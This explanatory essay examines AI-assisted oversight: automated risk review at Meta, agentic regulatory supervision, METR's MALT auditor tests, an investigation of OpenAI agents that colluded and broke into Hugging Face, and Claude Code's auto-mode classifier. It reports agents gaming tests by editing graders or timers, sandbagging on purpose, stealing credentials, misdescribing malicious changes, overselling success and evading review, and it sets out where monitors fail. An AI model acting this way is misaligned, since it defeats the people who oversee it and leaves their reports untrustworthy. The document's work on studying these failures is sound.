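Meta has automated much of its review of new products for privacy and safety risks. Previously, human assessors had to approve a product before launch. According to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025), internal documents showed that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself would then verify that it had met the requirements.

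Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing those that no human had assessed. But the documents showed that it was considering automation for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that product teams are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". The campaign group EPIC objected in *Does Meta Care About User Safety* that a risk assessment must consider who will use a product and whom it will affect, as well as how it works.

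Meta disputes NPR's account. In *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and denied that the changes were about replacing human reviews.

Meta has since described the programme itself in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (Protti, 2026), written by its chief compliance and privacy officer for products. Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year. In most cases AI now does a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases. The AI also fills in documents and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code, when changes are easier to make. Protti wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", which matches NPR's report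 on that point.

Protti reports "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no figures for errors or harm. Faster reviews and more consistent paperwork would not show that the AI catches more risks. Meta could test this by comparing the AI with experienced reviewers on the same proposals. It could also publish how often serious problems emerge after launch in products that no human reviewed.

### AI on the regulator's side

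Regulators could use AI to read what companies send them and ask further questions. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) recommends this to the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the UK. Supervision now happens in episodes. A firm interprets its obligations, gathers evidence and submits a report, which officials compare with their expectations. Under the proposed "agentic supervisory model", AI agents would sort the submissions, test the evidence, draft requests for information and track unresolved issues. The firm's own agents might answer some of the requests.

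The strongest argument for the proposal is that it could catch problems no single firm can see. Suppose 50 lenders use the same AI model, and an update makes it slightly more likely to reject self-employed applicants. Each lender sees a small change that could be chance. A regulator that compared results from all 50 could recognise the pattern within days. Firms would have to send timely data in a common format, which small firms may find difficult.

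Mills describes a range of human roles, from an operator who uses AI as a tool to an observer who watches it act within limits. He advises the FCA to stop one step before the observer role, so that AI may prepare a supervisory action but an official must approve it. The FCA's board and executive have yet to decide on the recommendations. Much of the model is about using AI to supervise firms, whether or not those firms use AI. The monitoring of shared models comes closest to governing AI with AI.

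O'Keefe and Frazier add that a regulator's AI could answer companies' questions about the law almost instantly. Companies could disclose confidential plans to it, which no official would read unless a dispute arose. This might encourage companies to ask before they act.

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, agree that real-time oversight of autonomous AI is feasible only with automation. But they doubt regulators have the expertise to identify system-wide risks, and suggest the law might require the major AI providers to do that analysis. The regulator would then depend even more on information from the companies it supervises.

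### When one AI writes the report and another accepts it

If companies and regulators both use AI, a company's system could write a compliance report and a regulator's system could accept it without anyone checking the facts. Suppose a bank's AI writes that trained staff review every loan refusal, but one employee actually approves 900 refusals a day without opening the files. The regulator's AI rates the statement as clear, complete and consistent with the law, so a false report passes even though both systems have done their tasks well. If both run on the same model, they may also fail to flag the same implausible claims.

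This can happen without the company lying, since its AI may have copied the statement from an old policy document. Reed and colleagues also point out that careful monitoring can create evidence against the company that does it, which gives companies a reason to monitor less closely. A company's report can then be honest about everything it knows but omit whatever it chose not to find out.

Human-written reports can be just as false, and officials often accept those too. Automation makes the problem worse because it can produce convincing documents with almost no effort. A detailed report used to show at least that someone had spent time on the subject. There are three main ways to check reports against the facts.

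**Random inspection.** An inspector who visits the bank can watch the employee work and open some of the files. If a regulator inspects 2% of reports at random, a single false report has a 2% chance of being inspected. If the lie saves the company €100,000, the penalty must exceed €5 million to make lying unprofitable on average, even if inspectors always find the truth. If a company submits 50 false reports, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be inspected. Random inspection therefore works better against companies that lie repeatedly than against those that lie once. It works badly for facts that have changed by the time the inspector arrives.

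O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators might inspect a company less often if it properly uses an approved compliance tool. A company that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information would not get this benefit. But someone has to discover the bad information first, so the regulator would still need to inspect some of these companies at random.

The regulator could demand the bank's raw logs instead of a summary. A timestamped log of approvals would show 900 decisions in a day, some seconds apart, and AI makes it practical to read such records in bulk. Forging thousands of consistent entries is also harder than writing one false sentence, though AI may make forgery easier too. But the bank still decides what its systems record, and as the serious-incident example shows, some essential facts never reach a log. Raw logs also contain customers' private information, which the regulator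 must then protect.

**Independent measurement.** A regulator could send the bank pairs of fictitious loan applications that differ only in the applicant's ethnicity, and compare the answers. It could check the hospital system's rankings against death records. Neither check relies on the company's description of itself. But these checks show results, not causes, and they need enough cases to separate a real difference from chance. An AI system might also recognise the fictitious applications and treat them differently, as a car with a defeat device changes how it runs during an emissions test.

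These checks make up for some of each other's weaknesses. An inspector can use logs to decide which files to open, and an unexplained difference in test results can justify demanding more logs. AI can help with all of them, as long as some of the evidence comes from a source the company does not control.

### Searching for loopholes

A company can also game a rule without lying, by finding a loophole that defeats the rule's purpose. Lawyers have always looked for loopholes, but the search is easier when a machine can check the rule. An AI system can propose thousands of product designs or company structures, test each one for compliance and keep the cheapest that passes.

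Such a search might find a way around the $10 million threshold in O'Keefe and Frazier's example. A developer could take a model that cost $9 million to train, spend another $9 million on further training, and argue that neither stage crosses the threshold. The drafters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, anticipated a similar move. They included models that a developer had adapted from a covered model, if the adaptation cost more than $10 million and used enough computing power. This closed one gap, but it also created a new threshold that developers could try to stay below.

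Ohm warns that cheap compliance may tempt legislators to write laws too complex for people to understand, and that this complexity could create new opportunities for arbitrage and fraud. Each added exception gives an automated search more combinations to try. If adding rules costs companies almost nothing, legislators have one less reason to keep laws simple.

Legislators can run the same search before they pass a law. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to help regulators draft and compare many more versions of a rule. Drafters are still at a disadvantage, because they have to close every important gap and a company needs to find only one. The law can therefore back up the precise rule with a broad standard, such as a ban on arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid the rule. A court can apply that standard to a scheme that nobody foresaw. The drawback is that companies can no longer be sure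 that passing the automated test is enough.

A compliance test can help someone build what the law is meant to prevent. O'Keefe and Frazier note that a malicious developer could use their proposed pathogen tool as a reward signal, training a model to score higher on the ability the tool detects. The bill would make this easier by requiring that the tool be available to every regulated firm. Limiting how often each firm can use the tool and recording every use would reduce the risk, since training a model this way usually takes many more evaluations than checking one.

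## Using AI to read the records of other AI systems

A regulator that demands a company's raw logs, or a developer that stores everything its agents do, still has to find the few entries that matter. An AI auditor is an overseer that reads such records. It reads them after the agent has acted, so it cannot prevent a harmful action as a prior check might. But it can review a whole task from start to finish, and no agent has to wait for its answer.

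### How an AI auditor works

METR (2025), a research nonprofit that tests AI models, published the instructions for a simple auditor that reads agents' transcripts. An audit of this kind has five steps:

1. Software cuts the transcript into chunks. Each chunk comes with the first five messages, so that the auditor knows what the task was.
2. A language model compares the chunk with written criteria. One version asks whether the agent tried to get a high score in an unintended way, for example by changing the scoring program or rewriting tests to make them easier. It also lists things that do not count as cheating, such as adding new tests.
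3. The model gives a score from 0 (definitely no cheating) to 10 (definitely cheating) and explains it.
4. The operator chooses a threshold and flags every transcript that scores above it.
5. People read the flagged transcripts, or a sample of them, along with a random sample of the rest, and decide what really happened.

The threshold sets the balance between misses and false alarms, but the operator may not be able to adjust that balance finely, because METR found that models rarely gave scores between the two extremes of the ten-point scale. If nearly every score is 0 or 10, moving the threshold from 4 to 6 changes almost nothing.

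Some AI auditors produce verdicts instead of scores. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a model labels an agent's actions as benign, suspicious or malicious, and the system flags a transcript with one malicious action or three suspicious ones. To save money, the system can use simple rules to decide when to run the model. The table compares three versions of the system. Developers charge for their models by the token, which is a word or part of a word.

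| Version | Unsafe transcripts caught | False-alarm rate | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the rules | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| Model with untuned rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
| Model with tuned rules and instructions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

The tuned version costs less than a third as much as the first and halves the false alarms, but it misses more. The untuned rules made the auditor much worse, so an operator who adds a filter to save money has to measure the errors again.

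Reading transcripts can also reveal faults in a test. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes how researchers used Docent, a tool for analysing transcripts, to find benchmarks with unsolvable problems. An agent is not at fault for failing such a problem, but it may start looking for a way to cheat.

### METR's labelled transcripts

In October 2025 METR released MALT, a collection of 10,919 labelled transcripts for testing auditors. The transcripts show 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks, and the collection concentrates on two kinds of misbehaviour.

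Reward hacking is a form of gaming in which an AI system gets a high score by exploiting the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. In one MALT task, an agent had to speed up a program that trains a model. The agent skipped the training and handed in a link to the original model.

Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse than one can. A model might do this to hide a dangerous ability, or to sabotage work while appearing to try.

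MALT's examples of reward hacking and sandbagging come from different sources. The dataset has 103 transcripts in which agents hacked rewards without anyone telling them to. METR found these by looking for unusually high or low scores and keywords such as "cheating" and "hack", and by using some automated classification. People then reviewed each transcript. METR found no natural examples of serious sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways, then had another model delete any mention of the instruction from the written reasoning.

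The best auditor, GPT-5, caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging at a false-alarm rate of 5%. METR chose 5% because its staff could review about that many false alarms during an evaluation. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the auditor made little difference to the detection of reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code. But it made sandbagging harder to detect, since a deliberate mistake can look like an accidental one.

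Some of the misses were obvious to people. One agent, asked to make a program faster, changed the clock the scorer relied on so that measured times were 1,000 times shorter. An auditor based on OpenAI's o4-mini gave this transcript a 0, with the explanation that the agent had improved the program without interfering with any timers. An auditor's explanation can be as wrong as its score, and a reviewer who reads only the explanation would not notice the error.

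METR warns that these tests may overstate how well auditors work. The prompted sandbagging is often blatant, and a model that tried to hide its behaviour could be subtler. The main tests also left out transcripts with other kinds of odd behaviour. When METR put them back, the auditors performed worse, partly because they mistook one kind of misbehaviour for another. Because of how METR collected the examples, MALT is also less likely to include reward hacks that left no unusual score or telltale word, so the 13% miss rate applies only to cases that somebody found.

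### Tests with newer models

A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated METR's tests with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system to solve a programming contest problem. It detected that it shared a code library with the program that would grade it, and edited the grading function so that every answer passed. Its written reasoning described the plan explicitly.

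OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a summary of the study, reports that GPT-5 caught about 98% of the reward hacking but missed subtle cases. METR's own figure for GPT-5 was 87%. Neither figure is precise, because with only about a hundred natural examples, ten transcripts can move the result by ten points.

The sandbagging result hardly improved in a year in which models became far more capable, possibly because the transcript does not contain the evidence needed. METR points out that skilful sandbagging could look like the work of a weaker model. An auditor might have to compare a model's results across many tasks to detect it, since reading a single record more carefully would not help.

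Two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have gotten both models to comply, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. An operator has to plan for refusals, because software that treats a missing verdict as "no violation found" would pass transcripts that no model had labeled.

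Hall and Thompson also used a second dataset, of risky behaviour by agents working for real users. They conclude from the study as a whole that using current auditors to catch nearly every serious case is not feasible, because the false alarms multiply. They consider them extremely useful, however, for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

Both conclusions concern the kind of misbehaviour in their data. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which an expert researcher secretly sabotaged experiments. The best AI auditors probably did better than people with AI assistance, but both failed to identify most of the sabotage. Detection rates of 80% or more may therefore hold only for agents that make little effort to hide what they do.

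### Why most flags can be wrong

When bad transcripts are rare, nearly all of an auditor's flags are wrong, even if the auditor is as good as those in Hall and Thompson's tests. Suppose an operator has a million transcripts and 1 in 1,000 is bad. An auditor that catches 80% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones would flag 800 bad transcripts and 49,950 good ones, so under 2% of its flags would be right.

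| Base rate | Bad transcripts in a million | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 49,500 | 13.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 49,995 | 0.16% |

OpenTools gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of flags are right. An auditor with the error rates in the table would reach that ratio only if 4% of all transcripts were bad.

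The auditor still saves a great deal of work. If a person needs ten minutes to check a transcript, the 50,750 flagged ones would take almost five working years, compared with more than 90 for the full million. But the reviewer would find nothing wrong in about 98% of the flagged transcripts, and when problems are that rare, people easily become inattentive and oversee poorly.

When AI agents misbehave less often, a smaller share of an auditor's flags are correct. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If cheating becomes ten times rarer and the auditor stays the same, each of its flags becomes almost ten times less likely to be correct.

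For half the flags to be right at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the auditor could raise only 800 false alarms, a rate of 0.08%, or about one-sixtieth of the rate in the tests. If a second auditor rechecked the flags, with the same error rates and independent mistakes, about 640 correct flags and 2,500 false alarms would remain, so one flag in five would be right. Together, the two auditors would miss 360 of the 1,000 bad transcripts instead of 200. In practice, the gain would be smaller because the auditors would tend to make the same mistakes.

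Developers can also train AI auditors, although the training can encourage false alarms. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained auditors that question a model instead of reading its records. When they rewarded an auditor for finding concerning behaviour, it learned to manufacture alarming findings. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including models that had no concerning behaviour to find. The second measure was necessary to keep false alarms low. With it, a small model performed about as well as a much larger one without this training.

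### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

Hall and Thompson conclude, more optimistically, that auditors can estimate the base rate of bad transcripts even when they cannot identify every one. This sounds plausible because an estimate does not require every flag to be right. Pollsters, for example, can correct for people who misreport their vote if they know how many do.

The raw flag rate is a poor estimate. In the example with a million transcripts it is 5.075%, about fifty times the true base rate of 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, with error rates measured on examples that people have labelled:

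**Base rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)**

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how the formula follows from the way flags arise. Every flag is either a correct flag on a bad transcript or a false alarm on a good one. The flag rate therefore equals the detection rate times the base rate, plus the false-alarm rate times the share of good transcripts. Solving this equation for the base rate gives the correction. In the example, the result is (5.075 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 0.1%, which is the true base rate.

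The operator has to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the operator assumes 4.9% when the true rate is 5%, the estimate becomes (5.075 − 4.9) ÷ (80 − 4.9), or 0.23%, more than double the true value. If the operator assumes 5.1%, the estimate is negative, which is impossible. The same small errors matter little when misbehaviour is common.

| True base rate | Flag rate | Estimate assuming 4.9% false alarms | Estimate assuming 5.1% false alarms |
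|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.075% | 0.23% | Below zero |
| 2% | 6.5% | 2.13% | 1.87% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 10.12% | 9.88% |

Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a model that compares reviews of scientific papers, does this whenever the flag rate is below the false-alarm rate. The arithmetic is sensible, but a reader who sees "0%" may think the auditor found good evidence of no misbehaviour.

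MALT has 1,014 transcripts that people confirmed to be benign. If an auditor flags 5% of them, chance alone means that its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.7% to 6.3%. In the example, that range would allow estimates of the share of bad transcripts from zero to 1.8%, when the true share is 0.1%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 180,000 confirmed benign transcripts. Anyone able to label that many could instead label a random sample of the operator's own transcripts and skip the auditor. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten bad ones, enough for a rough estimate.

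It takes less work to have people check a random sample of the flags. In the example, about 16 of 1,000 sampled flags would be correct. Applying that share to all 50,750 flags gives roughly 800 correct ones, and dividing by the detection rate of 80% gives 1,000 bad transcripts in the million. By chance, the sample could easily contain 9 or 26 correct flags instead of 16, so the estimated base rate could range from about 0.06% to 0.17%. That range is far narrower than the correction formula could give with MALT's benign transcripts, and this method requires no assumption about the false-alarm rate. It still depends on the detection rate, which nobody knows for kinds of misbehaviour missing from the test data.

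When the auditor is weak, the correction magnifies errors in the flag rate, because the formula divides by the gap between the auditor's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. An error of one percentage point in the flag rate changes the estimate by about 1.3 points if those rates are 80% and 5%, but by 10 points if they are 30% and 20%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that corrected estimates can get sharply worse as the quality of the judging model falls. It also cites older work in epidemiology showing that a corrected estimate can have a larger average error than an uncorrected one.

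If the auditor flags nothing, no formula can correct for what it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge in a working system of agents that handle transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known problem patterns, and on one set of data it raised no flags. That result was compatible with no problems or with many, but a manager might easily have taken it to mean that everything was fine.

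Operators may care more about trends in misbehaviour than about its exact rate. They can compare flag rates from month to month without knowing the auditor's error rates, as long as the error rates stay the same. But a new model may write longer transcripts or describe its work differently. If that raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 5.1%, the flag rate would rise more than if misbehaviour doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%. So the operator has to measure the error rates again whenever the agents change.

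Estimates are more reliable for more common behaviour. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used AI judges to review 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe cases of overselling success, such as an agent that announced it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not convert. Another 2% or so contained severe cases of evading review, for example by adding code to a project's main version without authorisation. If a judge that detects 80% of cases flagged 2% of sessions, the true rate would be 2.5% with no false alarms and about 1.3% with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A company could learn from either figure that the problem is real and roughly how large it is.

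So Hall and Thompson are right about behaviour that occurs in at least a few percent of transcripts. When behaviour occurs in one task in a thousand or fewer, an auditor is more useful for choosing which transcripts people should read. The most dangerous kinds of misbehaviour are likely to be rare.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators then had to work out what the agents had done and why, which is a much less defined task than scoring one transcript. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident and the investigation.

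OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a particular vulnerability to break into software and retrieve some data, called a flag, as proof. According to the benchmark's creators, roughly 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into in the intended way, so many of the agents had an impossible task.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some of them, looking for a way to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a shared system for downloading software packages. On 8 July, one agent began using this system as a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually joined, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

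Many of the agents worked together on ways to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer. They hoped data on Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and shared them. The next day, the agents found a way to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined in because they thought it would help the group.

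### How the investigators used AI

Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and METR states that no removal was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigators acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their decisions about the text.

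They received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts to 10,000 novels. A person reading one novel every working day would need about 45 years to finish them.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents, which often directed groups of other agents, looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to read. OpenAI raised the limit on how much text the agents could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much for three people to check thoroughly.

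The investigators made one check that did not depend on the agents' interpretation. During the second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI later traced six with a more detailed search, still fewer than half. The investigators reported that they might be missing important events, and OpenAI assembled a much larger set of transcripts. After repeating the check, the investigators concluded that the agents in this set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

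### Three limits of the analysis

METR gives three reasons for caution about what the analysis agents reported.

The agents probably made errors that nobody caught. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

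The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described the change as harmless diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote up this episode did not clearly state that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

The investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case. It suggested that the first agent may have made the behaviour sound more worrying than it was, because the attacker had "approval from the board". This meant the message board, where the approval had come from other agents involved in the attack. The second agent added that, as far as the attacker knew, the project's owner might also have approved. METR saw no sign that either analysis agent was lying, but the second opinion made the account less accurate,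 and a person noticed this only by examining the details.

Finally, METR could not exclude deliberate deception. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so copies of the model had knowingly taken part in the activity it was now analysing. The investigators did not notice any lies, but they were not confident that they would have noticed them. An auditor that favours its own kind could also mislead them without lying, by choosing more flattering passages.

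These limits affect some findings more than others. The number of agents on the message board comes largely from a text search for the board's location, which anyone with the data could repeat. Claims about why the agents joined the attack, or how well they cooperated, depend much more on passages that GPT-5.6 Sol selected and summarised. The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol to search all the transcripts for attempts to deceive people. They warn that it may have missed stronger examples than those it found, especially if there were few.

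### Whether the approach fell short

Despite these problems, METR judges that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. AI helped the investigators understand the incident much faster.

Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, draws a harsher conclusion from the same investigation. He thinks one answer to warnings about rogue AI, that humanity will have plenty of AI on its own side, has now had a real-world test and "came up short". He compares the second analysis agent's reasoning to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers approved the job. He also quotes Greenblatt, who half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Albergotti thinks adequate tools for keeping AI in check may require investment on a scale that only governments can support.

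METR and Albergotti largely agree on the facts but judge the result by different standards. METR compares it with the very little that three people could have learned in six days without AI. Albergotti compares it with what people would need to control dangerous AI systems, and by that standard an AI analyst that excuses an attacker is alarming.

His conclusion goes further than the evidence in one respect. The investigation began more than two weeks after the attack had ended, so it tested whether AI can reconstruct an incident from records, not whether it can detect or stop one in progress. METR also judged the work infeasible only "in the amount of time we had". How much to trust the AI analysis therefore depended partly on time and money. With six months and thirty people, the investigators could have read far more of the important transcripts themselves and used AI mainly to find them.

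Neither side knows how much the analysis agents missed, because nobody measured it. The MALT results do not show this, since those auditors scored single transcripts against fixed criteria, while these agents had to reconstruct events from more than a thousand transcripts. Future investigators could plant invented episodes in copies of real transcripts, including a malicious act with an innocent description, and count how many the analysis agents report accurately. They could also have people read a few dozen randomly chosen transcripts in full and compare their accounts with the agents'.

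## Approving, blocking and penalising the actions of AI systems

An AI auditor can find that an agent broke a rule, but the finding changes nothing until someone acts on it. An operator can step in earlier by checking each action before it happens or halting the system at a fixed limit. A penalty after the fact helps only if it changes what the system or its operator does next.

### Approval before an action

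In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic describes the process, which has four steps:

1. Software immediately allows actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files. It also allows edits inside the project's own folder, because the user can review those later.
2. For other actions, such as running a command or sending data to a website, the classifier gives a quick yes or no without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
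3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the same information again and reasons in writing before it decides.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over the approvals.

The classifier has more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, weakening security or skipping a review on shared systems. It treats anything the agent decided by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier because a persuasive explanation could lead it to allow a bad command.

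Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, on real "overeager" actions, and on invented attempts to leak data. An overeager action serves the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve of, such as using a password the agent happened to find.

| Version | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 invented data leaks |
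|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes most of the false alarms, but it also overturns some correct blocks, so the miss rate rises. Suppose 10 in 10,000 actions are overeager. With the quick answer alone, the classifier would block about 9 of them and 849 acceptable actions, and most users would soon turn it off. With the reasoning step, it would block about 8 of them and 40 acceptable ones. Only one block in six would be justified, but a wrong block usually just makes the agent try once more, while a false alarm from an auditor takes up a person's time.

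The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so by chance alone the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic accepts that for people who review every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

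Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic about its customers, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure, so it doesn't show that the classifier stopped anything dangerous.

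### People and auto mode on the same commands

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which people and auto mode judged the same commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and the testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands and auto mode blocked 937.

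| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 86% of the commands, while auto mode missed 11%. Adding a tester's approval to auto mode would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' miss rate, since they blocked only about 17% of the commands even early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

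The study has several limits. The testers may have been careless because mistakes in the test environment could not harm their own projects, although they also knew that someone was evaluating them. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real overeager action can look like sensible problem-solving. The published comparison also gives no false-alarm rates for these sessions, and an overseer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode's low false-alarm rate in the earlier test makes it unlikely that its score came from indiscriminate blocking.

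Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, which makes the product more attractive. Still, a somewhat favourable study design cannot explain a gap as large as 89% to 14%. Auto mode very probably catches more blatant dangers than people who click through requests. The study did not test whether auto mode does better than an engineer who knows the system and reads every command.

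Anthropic's data from real use is weaker evidence. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and one Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure, as Anthropic recommends. If many users do the same, the manual sessions contain riskier work, and the comparison overstates the benefit of auto mode.

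Two outside companies also tested auto mode for Anthropic. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held for attacks Anthropic had never seen.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the classifier had little to stop. The results for OpenAI's competing mode, Auto-review, are more informative about approval by AI. It cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to about 6%, and OpenAI has since released a newer version.

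When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it kept the settings users had already chosen. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. The change makes most sense for users who had stopped reviewing permission requests. Users approved 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users who review carefully have less to gain and can still choose manual approval, but many people never change a default.

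### The five-second pause in the flash crash

An automatic halt requires no judgement about what a user meant. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share and futures prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Staff of the US futures and share market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, investigated the crash. Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of their report.

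At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. A program sold the contracts at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold even faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

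At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Duffy (2010), executive chairman of the exchange's parent company, explained the rule to Congress in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*. When stop orders would move the price by more than six points, the software stops matching buyers with sellers, though traders can still enter, change and cancel orders. A stop order is an instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. Just before the pause, one stop order moved the price from 1062 to 1058.25, which set off another that moved it to 1056. Trading resumed at 1056.75, and within about three minutes the price reached 1097.

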